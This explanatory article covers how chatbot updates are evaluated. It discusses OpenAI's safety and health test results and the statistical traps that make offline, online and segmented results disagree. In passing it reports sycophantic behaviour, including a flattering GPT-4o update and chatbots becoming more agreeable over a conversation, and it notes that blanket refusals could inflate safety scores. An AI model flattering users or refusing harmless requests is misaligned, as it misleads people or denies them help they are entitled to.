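OpenAI also found a regression on self-harm in a new kind of test. In its older tests, the user's messages are fixed in advance. In the new ones, a simulated user reacts to the chatbot, so an early answer can calm the conversation or make it worse. A grader checks every answer, which should catch problems that develop slowly, such as a chatbot that becomes more and more agreeable. But OpenAI makes its simulated users adversarial, so they may push the chatbot harder than most people would. And because the score is the share of acceptable answers, a conversation with 19 good answers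 and one catastrophic one still gets 95%.

Splitting the results by subject may not be enough, because results can improve in some parts of a subject and worsen in others. With GPT-5.3 Instant, the overall score on HealthBench fell slightly, from 55.4% to 54.1%. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own criteria for a good answer. The score on HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that doctors have agreed on, fell from 95.8% to 95.3%.

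That half-point fall combined much larger gains and losses. The model improved by 4.4 points at asking for important missing information and by 4.0 at expressing doubt when nobody could be certain. It became 10.1 points worse at finding out more before referring someone to a doctor, and 5.5 points worse when the health care available locally mattered in a way that wasn't obvious. A person in a remote village who needs to know whether a symptom justifies a day's journey might notice these two declines much more than the half-point fall.

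### Why offline and online tests can disagree

Simulated conversations and online experiments again gave different results in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm in simulated conversations than the model it replaced, but the online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI promised to investigate the disparities, as it had in March.

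Both results can be right. Suppose that 1% of real conversations about self-harm are as hard as those in the offline tests. In these, bad answers rise from 7.7% to 10.5%, as they did with GPT-5.3 Instant. In the easier 99%, they fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. The rates over all conversations about self-harm are then

$$\text{old} = 0.01 \times 7.7\% + 0.99 \times 0.2\% = 0.275\%,$$

$$\text{new} = 0.01 \times 10.5\% + 0.99 \times 0.1\% = 0.204\%.$$

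With these invented shares, an accurate online test would show about a quarter fewer bad answers, even though people in the most dangerous conversations would get more. The dilution problem described in the first section can therefore also affect a measure of safety.

Safeguards around the model may also explain why offline and online results differ. OpenAI runs its offline tests without them to make sure that the model itself behaves acceptably, but real users get the model with the safeguards. For instance, ChatGPT has an additional protection against graphic sexual content, so many of the bad answers in the tests on that subject might never reach anyone. The online result is the better guide to what users see on such a subject, while the offline result shows how much depends on the safeguard working.

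People also change what they write when a chatbot changes. If a less preachy version makes a suicidal user feel understood, the user may tell it more, which gives it more chances both to help and to fail. A test with a fixed set of messages can't capture this, and one with simulated users captures it only as well as they resemble real people. The online test includes such reactions if they develop before it ends.

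The last possibility is that the online test missed the increase. If the old version gave ten bad answers about self-harm during a test, the rise from 7.7% to 10.5% would mean fewer than four additional ones, and chance variation could easily hide a difference that small. In that case, seeing no increase online is a weak reason to release an update that has measurably worsened in the hard cases. OpenAI keeps measuring after a release and should get a more precise answer from the many more conversations it has then, but everyone has the new version by that point.

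The offline result deserves more weight when the possible harm is a death. It is evidence that the model got worse in some way, and a small online test can't rule out that this affects real people. If the decline were on a test of mild rudeness, waiting for the online numbers would do little harm.

### Tests for users under 18

Until August 2026, these cards had no separate scores for teenagers. The August card introduced tests based on difficult conversations about topics including self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and goods that minors can't legally buy. The rules for teenagers are stricter than those for adults. For example, the model shouldn't play out a romance with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

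OpenAI described gains on sexual content and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, but also reported no statistically significant differences from the earlier models, so the gains may be noise. The result also doesn't rule out a decline for teenagers, since a small test can miss real changes in either direction.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, came out a month later and scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for teenagers. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra also did better on conversations in which no single message reveals that a person is thinking of self-harm or violence. The card also includes a test of whether the model refuses harmless requests. Without this test, a company could raise every safety score by making the model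 refuse nearly everything, including a teenager's sensible questions about sex or medication.

These results show how the model behaves when the protections for minors are switched on. ChatGPT may not apply those protections to a teenager it misidentifies as an adult. The tests also do not measure the update's effect on teenagers as a group, because they cover only selected difficult conversations and do not track how young users fared afterwards.

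Astra's scores are also weak evidence about the model people get on the free plan. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'* reports that from 7 October 2026, the free plan and the low-priced Go plan ran on the smaller GPT-6 Luna, while subscribers to the more expensive plans got GPT-6 Sol. A teenager without a subscription may therefore be using a different model from the one with the best published scores.

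### Shorter and less flattering answers for free users

Three weeks later, on 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna again to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) gives the figures from OpenAI's addendum to the system card. Scores are out of 100. MentalHealthBench is OpenAI's test of how a model handles mental health situations.

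| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard (more difficult questions) | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The updated model also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model from August. OpenAI showed the size of the increase only in a chart.

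The 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench is probably not due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old version's score has the same standard error and the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, less than half the fall.

The shorter length also does not fully explain the lower health scores. Long answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. In August, it subtracted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and added points at the same rate for shorter answers. The average length fell by about 12% in the October update, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. If OpenAI used the same formula again and these lengths apply to HealthBench, the scores before the adjustment were about 58.5 and 54.0, a fall of 4.5 points. Under the formula, length accounts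 for about half of that fall.

This update looks like the reverse of the one in April 2025, since OpenAI reduced flattery and got worse results on accuracy and health. Ibrahim and colleagues had found the opposite, that training for warmth made models less accurate and training for coldness mostly didn't. But OpenAI changed the length and tone together, and perhaps other things, so the scores can't show which change made the results worse. Infobae, citing the AI website Mixed, also reports that OpenAI published no comparison showing how much the flattery had decreased.

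Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether users liked the updates either. The October 2025, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant cards contain no ratings or return rates, and Infobae mentions none for the new Luna. These releases are evidence that an update can improve some things and worsen others, but not that satisfaction rose at the same time.

The update mostly affected people who pay little or nothing for ChatGPT. It went to free, Go and logged-out users. Plus and Pro subscribers get this model only after they have used up their messages with the better one. An average over all ChatGPT users would mix the affected users with subscribers whose usual model hadn't changed.

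Only scores from the same card are safe to compare. Without adjustment for length, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1 on HealthBench in the March card and 47.9 in the August one. Its answers had become shorter, which accounts for about 2.5 of the 6.2 points, and the rest must come from changes in the model or in how OpenAI tested it. That unexplained difference of about 3.7 points is larger than the fall from 50.4 to 48.2. The drop from GPT-5.6 Luna's length-adjusted 53.3 in August to its successor's 48.2 is therefore not reliable evidence of a steady decline in health advice for free users.

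An update can also improve most in the subjects where mistakes are most dangerous. GPT-5.6 Luna reduced factual errors by over 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and by about 30% on OpenAI's other two sets of questions. A single error rate for all three sets would have understated the larger gain.

### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI wrote most of the tests described so far, and it uses some of them to improve its models. That is sensible, but scores can then improve faster than the model's behaviour does in situations the tests leave out. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* raises a similar concern about OpenAI's claims for an earlier free model, GPT-5.5 Instant. In OpenAI's monitoring of real traffic, the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. This is a useful check on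 HealthBench because it covers users' real questions, but nobody outside the company has verified it.

Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so they have to write their own or collect them from users. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test of six major models by the company Mpathic. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. A second test covered eating disorders, including cases where people present their symptoms as dieting, discipline or fitness.

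The models generally performed better when the risk of suicide was explicit than when it was unclear. A company that tests only explicit requests could therefore overestimate how safe its chatbot is for someone who hints at a plan without stating it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness on the suicide test. This ranking helps people choose between chatbots, but it doesn't show whether any company's latest update made its own chatbot better or worse. To measure that, Mpathic would have to run the same role plays on the old and new versions of each model before the company withdraws the old one.

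## Counting users, conversations or messages

In a set of 300 role plays, each role play counts once. In a live A/B test, some people send one message and others send hundreds, so the company has to choose whether to give equal weight to each user, each conversation or each message. Statisticians call whichever it chooses the unit of analysis, and the choice can determine whether an update looks successful.

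### One test, two verdicts

Suppose ten people use a chatbot. Nine light users send one message each, and one heavy user sends 91. Under the old version, each answer has a 70% chance of satisfying the user. The update raises this to 80% for the light users and cuts it to 50% for the heavy user.

Let $K$ be the number of users and $N_i$ the number of messages from user $i$. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to that user's message $j$ was satisfactory and 0 if it wasn't. Then

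$$\text{mean over users} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j} Y_{ij}\Big), \qquad \text{mean over messages} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} Y_{ij}}{\sum_{i} N_i}.$$

The first formula averages each user's answers and then averages the users. The second puts all the answers together. Under the new version they give, on average,

$$\frac{9 \times 80\% + 50\%}{10} = 77\%, \qquad \frac{9 \times 80\% + 91 \times 50\%}{100} = 52.7\%.$$

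Both calculations are correct, but one shows satisfaction rising by 7 points and the other shows it falling by 17.3. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018) point out in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* that the two means agree if all users have the same average or send the same number of messages. Both conditions are unlikely with a chatbot.

The mean over conversations depends on how the heavy user divides the 91 messages. If they are all in one conversation, the mean is 77% again. If they are split into thirteen conversations of seven messages each, it is 62.3%. The update looks like an improvement if there are four conversations or fewer, and like a decline if there are more.

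The choice of unit also makes a large difference in real chat logs. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied over 500,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their chats. Fiction made up 34% of the conversations, but only 7.1% of a sample with one conversation per user. Two percent of the people who generated fiction produced over 80% of the fiction conversations. An update that ruined the chatbot's stories would therefore look about five times as important if we counted conversations instead of people.

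Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat contains far too many heavy users to be typical. WildChat also identifies people only by their IP address, which several people may share. But activity was very uneven on Copilot too, and people who used it on many days wrote more complex messages and had more conversations about professional and creative subjects. These differences were present early on, so practice alone doesn't explain them. An update that improves professional writing and worsens quick factual answers could easily raise average satisfaction across messages while lowering it across users.

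### Why 20,000 messages may be worth 3,000

Whether a company averages over users, conversations or messages, it also needs to know how much chance could have affected the result. Ratings of messages from the same user are not independent evidence. Someone who writes to a chatbot all day about a theory of physics brings the same subject, standards and mood to every message, so their ninetieth rating adds little information to the first 89.

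The effect of treating messages as independent depends on the correlation $\rho$ between ratings of the same user's messages. It is 0 if one user's ratings are no more alike than ratings from different users, and 1 if each user's ratings are all the same. If every user sends $m$ messages, the variance of the mean rating over all messages is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the ratings were independent.

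Suppose that each arm of a test has 1,000 users who send 20 messages each, that 70% of answers are satisfactory and that $\rho$ is 0.3. The factor is then 6.7, so the 20,000 messages contain about as much information as 3,000 independent ones. An analyst who ignores this will calculate a standard error of 0.46 points for the difference between the arms, when the correct value is 1.19. A difference of 1.2 points will then look like strong evidence, although chance alone would produce one at least that large nearly a third of the time. If the update had no effect, the analyst would still find a "significant" one in about 45% of tests instead of the intended 5%.

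That figure is plausible. In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) repeatedly compared random groups of Facebook users who had all used the same version of its search. When they treated every search result shown as independent, nearly half of the comparisons came out significant after two weeks of data. False positives became more common over time because a longer test collects more observations from the same people. A company that extends a test to be safer can therefore become more confident in a result that is only noise.

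One correction, the delta method, treats the mean over messages as a ratio of two averages over users: satisfactory answers per user divided by messages per user. Let $S_i$ be the number of satisfactory answers that user $i$ got and $R$ the mean over messages. Then $d_i = S_i - R N_i$ is how many more satisfactory answers this user got than the overall rate would predict, and

$$\text{standard error of } R \approx \frac{\text{standard deviation of } d_i}{\bar N \sqrt{K}},$$

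where $\bar N$ is the average number of messages per user. Someone with one message can be at most one answer away from the prediction, but someone with 91 can be dozens away, so a few heavy users can account for most of the uncertainty.

Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on simulated data with 1,000 groups of observations, which could represent users and their page views. The true standard error was 0.00895. The delta method gave 0.00908, while the naive formula gave only 0.00522. A mixed-effects model, a standard tool for repeated measurements, got the standard error about right but estimated the mean as 0.547, when the true mean over observations was 0.667. The model weights large and small groups much more equally than a plain mean over observations does, so an analyst who uses it to correct the standard error may change the unit being averaged without noticing.

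The other correction is to resample whole users. A computer draws 1,000 users at random from the 1,000 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all of a user's messages each time that user is drawn. It calculates the mean, repeats this many times and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. In the example with ten users, about 35% of draws leave out the heavy user and give 80%, while the rest give between 50% and 53%. The figure of 52.7% therefore depends on a single person.

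Bakshy and Eckles gave each user a random weight, which works in much the same way. In tests with no real effect, this method gave about the right rate of false alarms. But in simulations where a change helped some advertisements and hurt others, its confidence intervals could also be too narrow, because thousands of users had seen the same advertisement. With a moderate effect of this kind, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 87.5% of the time. A chatbot test might have the same problem if many users click on the same suggested prompt.

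### Heavy users in short tests

A mean over users can still give heavy users too much weight, because a test includes only people who visit while it runs. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include all of the first group and about 50 of the second, so heavy users would make up two thirds of the test but only half of the population.

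With a chatbot, the bias could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a large service has nine light users for every heavy one, and the effects are the same as before, plus 10 points for light users and minus 20 for heavy ones. Heavy users visit every day, and light users visit one day in 20.

| Length of test | Heavy users' share of the test | Mean effect over users |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 69% | −10.7 points |
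| One week | 27% | +1.9 points |
| Two weeks | 18% | +4.7 points |
| Everyone included | 10% | +7.0 points |

Wang and colleagues show that if many people hardly ever visit, the bias in a common type of metric shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the test, so running it for twice as long removes only half of the bias. They propose a correction called the jackknife. The analyst leaves out one day at a time, sees how much the average result changes with a slightly shorter test and extrapolates to a very long one. In the two-week test above, leaving out a day lowers the estimate from 4.65 to 4.42, and the corrected estimate is

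$$14 \times 4.65 - 13 \times 4.42 \approx 7.6,$$

which is much closer to the true 7.0. The method assumes that the update doesn't change how often people visit. That is a poor assumption for a version like HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, which brought people back more often.

Overcounting heavy users may help a company notice harm, since these users had the worst outcomes in the trial by MIT and OpenAI. But a short test undercounts people who rarely open the chatbot, perhaps only when something has gone badly wrong.

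### Who leaves a rating

People choose whether to rate answers, so a mean over ratings also gives more weight to those who rate often, and it leaves out most people because they never rate.

Let $q$ be the true share of satisfactory answers, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user click a button. Then

$$\text{share of thumbs-up} = \frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}.$$

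Suppose that 80% of answers are satisfactory, and that 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users rate them. Only 44% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. This error would matter little in an A/B test if it were the same in both arms, but a warmer chatbot may prompt more satisfied users to leave a rating. If an update raises the share of satisfied users who do so from 1% to 2%, while the share of satisfactory answers falls to 75%, the share of thumbs-up rises to 55%.

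Whether feedback overrepresents happy or unhappy users probably depends on how people can give it. Most of the ratings of Claude in *Who's in Charge?* were thumbs-up. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined feedback that people write in the conversation, such as telling the chatbot that it has misunderstood. This feedback was often negative and rarely positive, and it became more common later in a conversation.

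*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tries to correct for selective rating. The basic idea is to calculate the share of each topic's ratings that are thumbs-up, then weight the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of ratings. This works if good and bad answers within a topic are equally likely to be rated, which is a strong assumption.

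They tested several versions of the correction on public data, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating which users would rate. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Corrections that used only the ratings and very vague assumptions were still off by 22 to 33 points. Adding a rough outside estimate of how much more often dissatisfied users rate reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Collecting more ratings can't provide that estimate, because a 44% share of thumbs-up could come from a good chatbot whose dissatisfied users rate more often or a mediocre one whose users all rate equally often. To get the estimate, a company would have to survey a random sample of users, including people who never rate, and get most of them to answer.

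### OpenAI's estimates by user and by message

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates in two units for how often conversations show possible signs of serious problems.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) |
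| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the two can't be compared directly.

The share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do. A critic can cite the 560,000 people a week who show possible signs, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculated from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, while a defender can reply that 9,999 messages in 10,000 show none. Both are right, because most people who show such signs also send plenty of ordinary messages.

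Together, the two figures give a rough estimate of how many messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania each affected user sends. ChatGPT handled over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the number of weekly users at 700 million. That is about 25 messages per user per week. Among 100,000 users, 70 would show possible signs in a week, in 250 of 2.5 million messages, or three to four messages each. If an update doubled the length of these 70 people's conversations about their delusions, the share of messages with possible signs would double to about 0.02%, but the share of users would stay at 0.07%.

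The share of users also depends on the period measured. A weekly figure of 0.07% would stay about the same over a month if the same people showed signs every week, but it could approach 0.28% if they were different people each week.

Detection errors also affect the two units differently. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. Suppose its system wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and one flagged message is enough to count a user. False flags would then make up a tenth of the 0.01% of messages flagged. But a user who sends 25 messages a week would have a 0.025% chance of being wrongly counted, which is more than a third of the 0.07% rate for users. Someone who sends 2,500 would have about a 2.5% chance, so heavy users would seem more troubled even if they weren't.

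A system that reads one message at a time will also miss some people at risk. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. For example, "I've given my dog to my sister" seems ordinary on its own, but it can be a warning sign if the same person wrote about suicide the day before.

### Which unit answers which question

A company should average satisfaction over users to find out whether most people like an update better, because heavy users then count no more than anyone else. Averaging over messages is better for judging whether the typical answer has improved. Counting the bad answers among all messages also shows how much harmful material the chatbot produces.

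A crisis that begins and ends in one conversation is best counted by conversation, because one catastrophic answer can outweigh all the good ones in it. Measuring delusions or dependence that develop over weeks requires following each user across conversations. The number of people at risk is also a count of users, and it is hard to interpret without the period it covers.

The company should decide whether to average over users, conversations or messages before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one gives the result it wants. If the averages over users and messages then lead to different conclusions, breaking down the results by how much people used the chatbot before the test should show who gained and who lost.

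## Simpson's paradox and changes in the mix of traffic

An overall average can rise even though the average in every segment falls, or the reverse. This can happen when the segments make up different shares of the two groups that a company compares. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951.

Suppose a company compares 1,000 conversations under the old version of its chatbot with 1,000 under the new one.

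| Subject | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 500 conversations, 90% approval | 900 conversations, 88% approval |
| Health | 500 conversations, 60% approval | 100 conversations, 55% approval |
| Total | 75% approval | 84.7% approval |

Approval is lower in both subjects, yet the total is 9.7 points higher, because the new version had far fewer health conversations and those get low ratings under either version. With the old mix of subjects, the new version would have scored

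$$0.5 \times 88\% + 0.5 \times 55\% = 71.5\% .$$

That is 3.5 points below the old version. Worse answers cost 3.5 points, and the easier mix added 13.2.

The misleading figure also looks more certain than the correct one. If the conversations are independent, the rise of 9.7 points has a standard error of 1.8 and would pass any conventional significance test, while the fall of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.9 and could be due to chance. The second standard error is larger mainly because the new version had only 100 health conversations.

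### Why random assignment prevents a full reversal

A properly run A/B test is very unlikely to produce a table like this if the company defines the segments by something fixed before the test, such as age. Random assignment gives both arms the same mix of segments in expectation, so the expected difference between the totals is the weighted sum of segment effects from the first section, $\sum_k p_k\,\tau_k$. No share $p_k$ is negative, so if the effect $\tau_k$ is negative in every segment, the sum must be negative too. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) states the general theorem that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely overall, provided that the action doesn't change the subpopulations' relative sizes.

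Chance can still make the share of casual users differ between the arms, but seldom by enough to hide the losses in the table. Suppose each arm has 1,000 users with one conversation each, and half of users mostly used the chatbot for casual chat before the test. Casual users would have to make up about 61% of the new arm to hide those losses, but in 95% of tests their share would be between 47% and 53%. Chance could reverse much smaller losses, but segment results that small would be hard to tell from noise.

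The proof applies only when every segment loses. If some segments gain, the total can still rise while a small group loses, as in the example with 98% and 2% of users. The proof also requires a mean over users, because the update can change each segment's weight in a mean over messages.

### Changing the traffic share during a test

Companies often give a new version to very few users at first, in case it has a serious fault, and then raise the share. Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009), in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, warn that raising the share during an experiment makes it easy to pick the wrong version. In their simplified example, a website with a million users a day gives the new version to 1% of them on Friday and 50% on Saturday. The table shows how many users convert, meaning they do what the company wants, such as buying something.

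| Day | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) |
| Saturday | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) |
| Both days | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version has a higher conversion rate than the old one on each day but a lower rate overall. This happens because Saturday's users convert less often, and they make up 98% of the new version's users but only 34% of the old version's. Each day is a valid randomised experiment, and the error comes from combining the two days' data.

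The same mistake can make an effect appear where none exists. In *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations*, Levin (2021) simulated a test at Yelp in which both versions had a conversion rate of 15% in winter and 30% in spring. The new version got 10% of users in winter and 50% in spring. Pooling the two seasons gave 20.4% for the old version and 27.5% for the new one, an apparent gain of about seven points even though the versions performed equally well in each season. A chatbot company could make this error within a week if people chat more casually at weekends and the company raises the new version's share of users on a Friday evening.

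Some companies use an algorithm called a multi-armed bandit to continuously adjust the share of users who see each version, sending more to whichever seems to be winning. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulated this for a fantasy football site whose new version suited frequent visitors and put off infrequent ones. Frequent visitors tend to arrive first, so the algorithm often settled on the new version too early. It usually picked the wrong version, and in 267 of 300 simulations it got fewer sign-ups than an ordinary A/B test. The cause is the same as in Simpson's paradox, although this isn't strictly an example of it, because neither version was better for everyone.

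### Comparing before with after

When everyone gets an update at once, the company can only compare the weeks before with the weeks after, and the mix of conversations may change for reasons unrelated to the update. Students return in September, for example, or a flu outbreak brings in more health questions.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured such shifts for five programs that write software and submit their changes for approval. People accepted 82.1% of the changes to documentation but only 66.1% of new features. For one agent, Claude Code, features grew by 18.4 percentage points as a share of its work, while documentation shrank by 23 points. At the average acceptance rates for all five agents, moving 18.4 points from documentation to features would alone lower acceptance by about 3 points. Claude Code had only 139 submissions, so its own figures are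 rough. Another agent, Devin, took on more features while its acceptance rate rose by 0.77 points a week, so it may have improved more than the trend suggests.

### Segments that the update itself alters

Even with random assignment, comparing results within segments can mislead if the segments depend on something that happens during the test, such as the subject or length of a conversation, because the update can move people from one segment to another. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that split users by whether they had seen extra links under a search result. Sessions per user rose significantly in both groups, but not overall. The new version showed the links to fewer people. Those who no longer saw them were less active than the rest of their old group and more active than the rest of their new one, so their move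 raised both averages without anyone searching more.

A chatbot update could raise the average rating in every segment while leaving every user worse off. Suppose that under the old version, 40 people have short conversations and rate the chatbot 3.0, 40 have long ones and rate it 4.5, and another 20 have long ones and rate it 3.5. The update moves those 20 into the short segment by shortening their conversations, and it lowers everyone's rating by 0.1. The average rating then rises from 3.0 to about 3.07 for short conversations and from about 4.17 to 4.4 for long ones.

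| Conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| Long | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| All | 3.70 | 3.60 |

Here the total is right and the segments are wrong, the opposite of the first example.

### When to trust the total

Pearl shows that we can't decide from the data alone whether to trust the overall result or the results within subgroups. In his example, 50% of the 40 patients who take a drug recover, compared with 40% of the 40 who don't. But among men, the rates are 60% with the drug and 70% without it, and among women they are 20% and 30%. The drug is harmful, and it looks beneficial overall only because men recover more often with or without it and make up 30 of the 40 patients who took it.

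Now suppose the two segments are patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment, with the same numbers. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, and nothing else links taking it with recovery, the total is correct. Comparing only patients whose blood pressure ended up the same would leave out one of the ways the drug helps.

Pearl's rule is to split by a feature if the treatment doesn't affect it and if splitting blocks every non-causal connection between treatment and outcome. A randomised test has no such connections, so the overall comparison needs no correction. Splitting by users' age or their use before the test is still safe and shows who gained. Splitting by conversation length may not be safe, because the update could affect it.

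Analyzing only rated conversations can mislead for a related reason. Pearl uses the example of two independent coin tosses. Once we know that at least one coin came up tails, the tosses are no longer independent, because if one is heads, the other must be tails. Similarly, whether a user leaves a rating depends on both the version and the user, so the raters in the two arms can differ even though the arms as a whole are alike.

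How to read the first table therefore depends on why health conversations fell from 500 to 100. If the company compared two months and a flu outbreak had ended in between, the breakdown is the better guide. If it ran an A/B test with equal numbers of users, the update probably caused the fall, and the rise in average approval is a real effect of the update. The rise may still be bad news, since the new version may have put people off asking about their health. Approval ratings can't show whether those people found help elsewhere, so the company should report the number of health conversations separately.

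### Checking the group sizes

A simple test can detect many of these problems. If a company plans to split 100,000 users equally and finds 50,600 in one arm and 49,400 in the other, it can square each deviation from the expected 50,000, divide by 50,000 and add the results:

$$\frac{600^2}{50{,}000} + \frac{600^2}{50{,}000} = 14.4 .$$

In this chi-square test, chance alone gives a value that high in only about 0.015% of cases. So something has probably gone wrong, even though a split of 50.6% to 49.4% looks harmless. Engineers call such an imbalance a sample ratio mismatch, and *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* describes it as one of the most useful signs of faulty data. Microsoft found it in about 6% of its A/B tests. At LinkedIn, it used to affect about 10% of the tests that analysed only users who met some condition.

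A company's own data cleaning can change the mix of users in a test. Dmitriev and colleagues report that Microsoft tested a slide show with 16 slides instead of 12 on the MSN homepage and saw engagement fall. The new version also had fewer users than expected. Some people had clicked through so many slides that a filter classified them as automated programs and removed them. Once the team fixed the filter, the results showed a large increase in engagement. A chatbot company that discards accounts with implausibly many messages could remove its heaviest users from the data in the same way.

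The company should also run the check within each segment. If 2,000 people in the old arm asked about health and only 1,800 in the new arm did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 0.1% of tests. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, the results for such a segment are invalid, and the results for the other segments often are too. But equal numbers don't prove that a segment contains similar people in both arms. An update could deter 200 frightened patients from asking about their symptoms and attract 200 people who want recipes, and the health segment's approval would then rise even if the answers were no better.

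When a metric is an average over conversations or messages, the number of them should also be checked. In another MSN test, links opened in a new browser tab, and the homepage's average loading time rose by 8.32%. The average rose because people no longer returned to the homepage with the back button, which had produced many of the fastest loads. A 7.8% drop in the number of loads revealed the problem.

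### Reversals in published evaluations

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, examined 33,596 submissions by the same five coding agents as Pinna and colleagues. Software projects accepted 53.8% of those that credited a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of the rest. This seems to show that human help does harm. But in four of the five agents, co-authored work did better, by as much as 41.2 points for GitHub's Copilot. The total was misleading because one agent, Codex, supplied 65% of the submissions, had a high acceptance rate and rarely credited anyone. (Codex's co-authored work did slightly worse, so the reversal wasn't complete.)

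The breakdown by agent was misleading too. More than half of Copilot's submissions without a co-author were drafts marked as unfinished. When Yu and colleagues compared submissions within the same project and left out those with only a single saved change, Copilot's advantage shrank to 4.8 points and was no longer significant, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A company that finds a reversal in a before-and-after comparison should therefore be wary of the first breakdown that explains it.

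Other studies use the term more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model against one kind of bias makes it worse on others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but in ambiguous situations the model became significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The study calls this Simpson's paradox. If the model answered the same questions before and after training, though, every segment had the same weight both times, so a full reversal was impossible and "dilution" is a better description.

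*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in languages where a model was less confident on average, its answers depended more on the reasoning it wrote out, with a correlation of −0.97 across languages. Within each language, the correlation between confidence and dependence was practically zero. None of these studies shows a full reversal between two versions of a chatbot.

### Fixed segments, standard weights and analysis by day

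The safest segments use information from before the test, such as a user's age or the subjects they asked about in the previous month. New users have no history, but they can be grouped by the subject of their first message, which they write before either version has answered them.

If the mix still differs between the groups, the company can standardise, which means giving each segment the same weight $w_k$ in both. If segment $k$ has the average approval $a_k$ under the old version and $b_k$ under the new one, then

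$$\text{standardised difference} = \sum_k w_k\,(b_k - a_k).$$

In the first table, the new version scores 3.5 points lower with the old mix and 2.3 points lower with the new mix. No choice of weights can make it score higher overall, because it scores lower in both subjects. When a version does better in some segments and worse in others, the weights can decide which version scores higher overall. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on science questions compared with questions on art and sports. The company should therefore choose the weights before it sees the results, for example by basing them on a typical month's conversations.

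Standardising can't correct for a change in who makes up each segment. If the 100 people who still asked about health after the update had the simplest questions, giving them more weight would not make them representative of the people who stopped asking.

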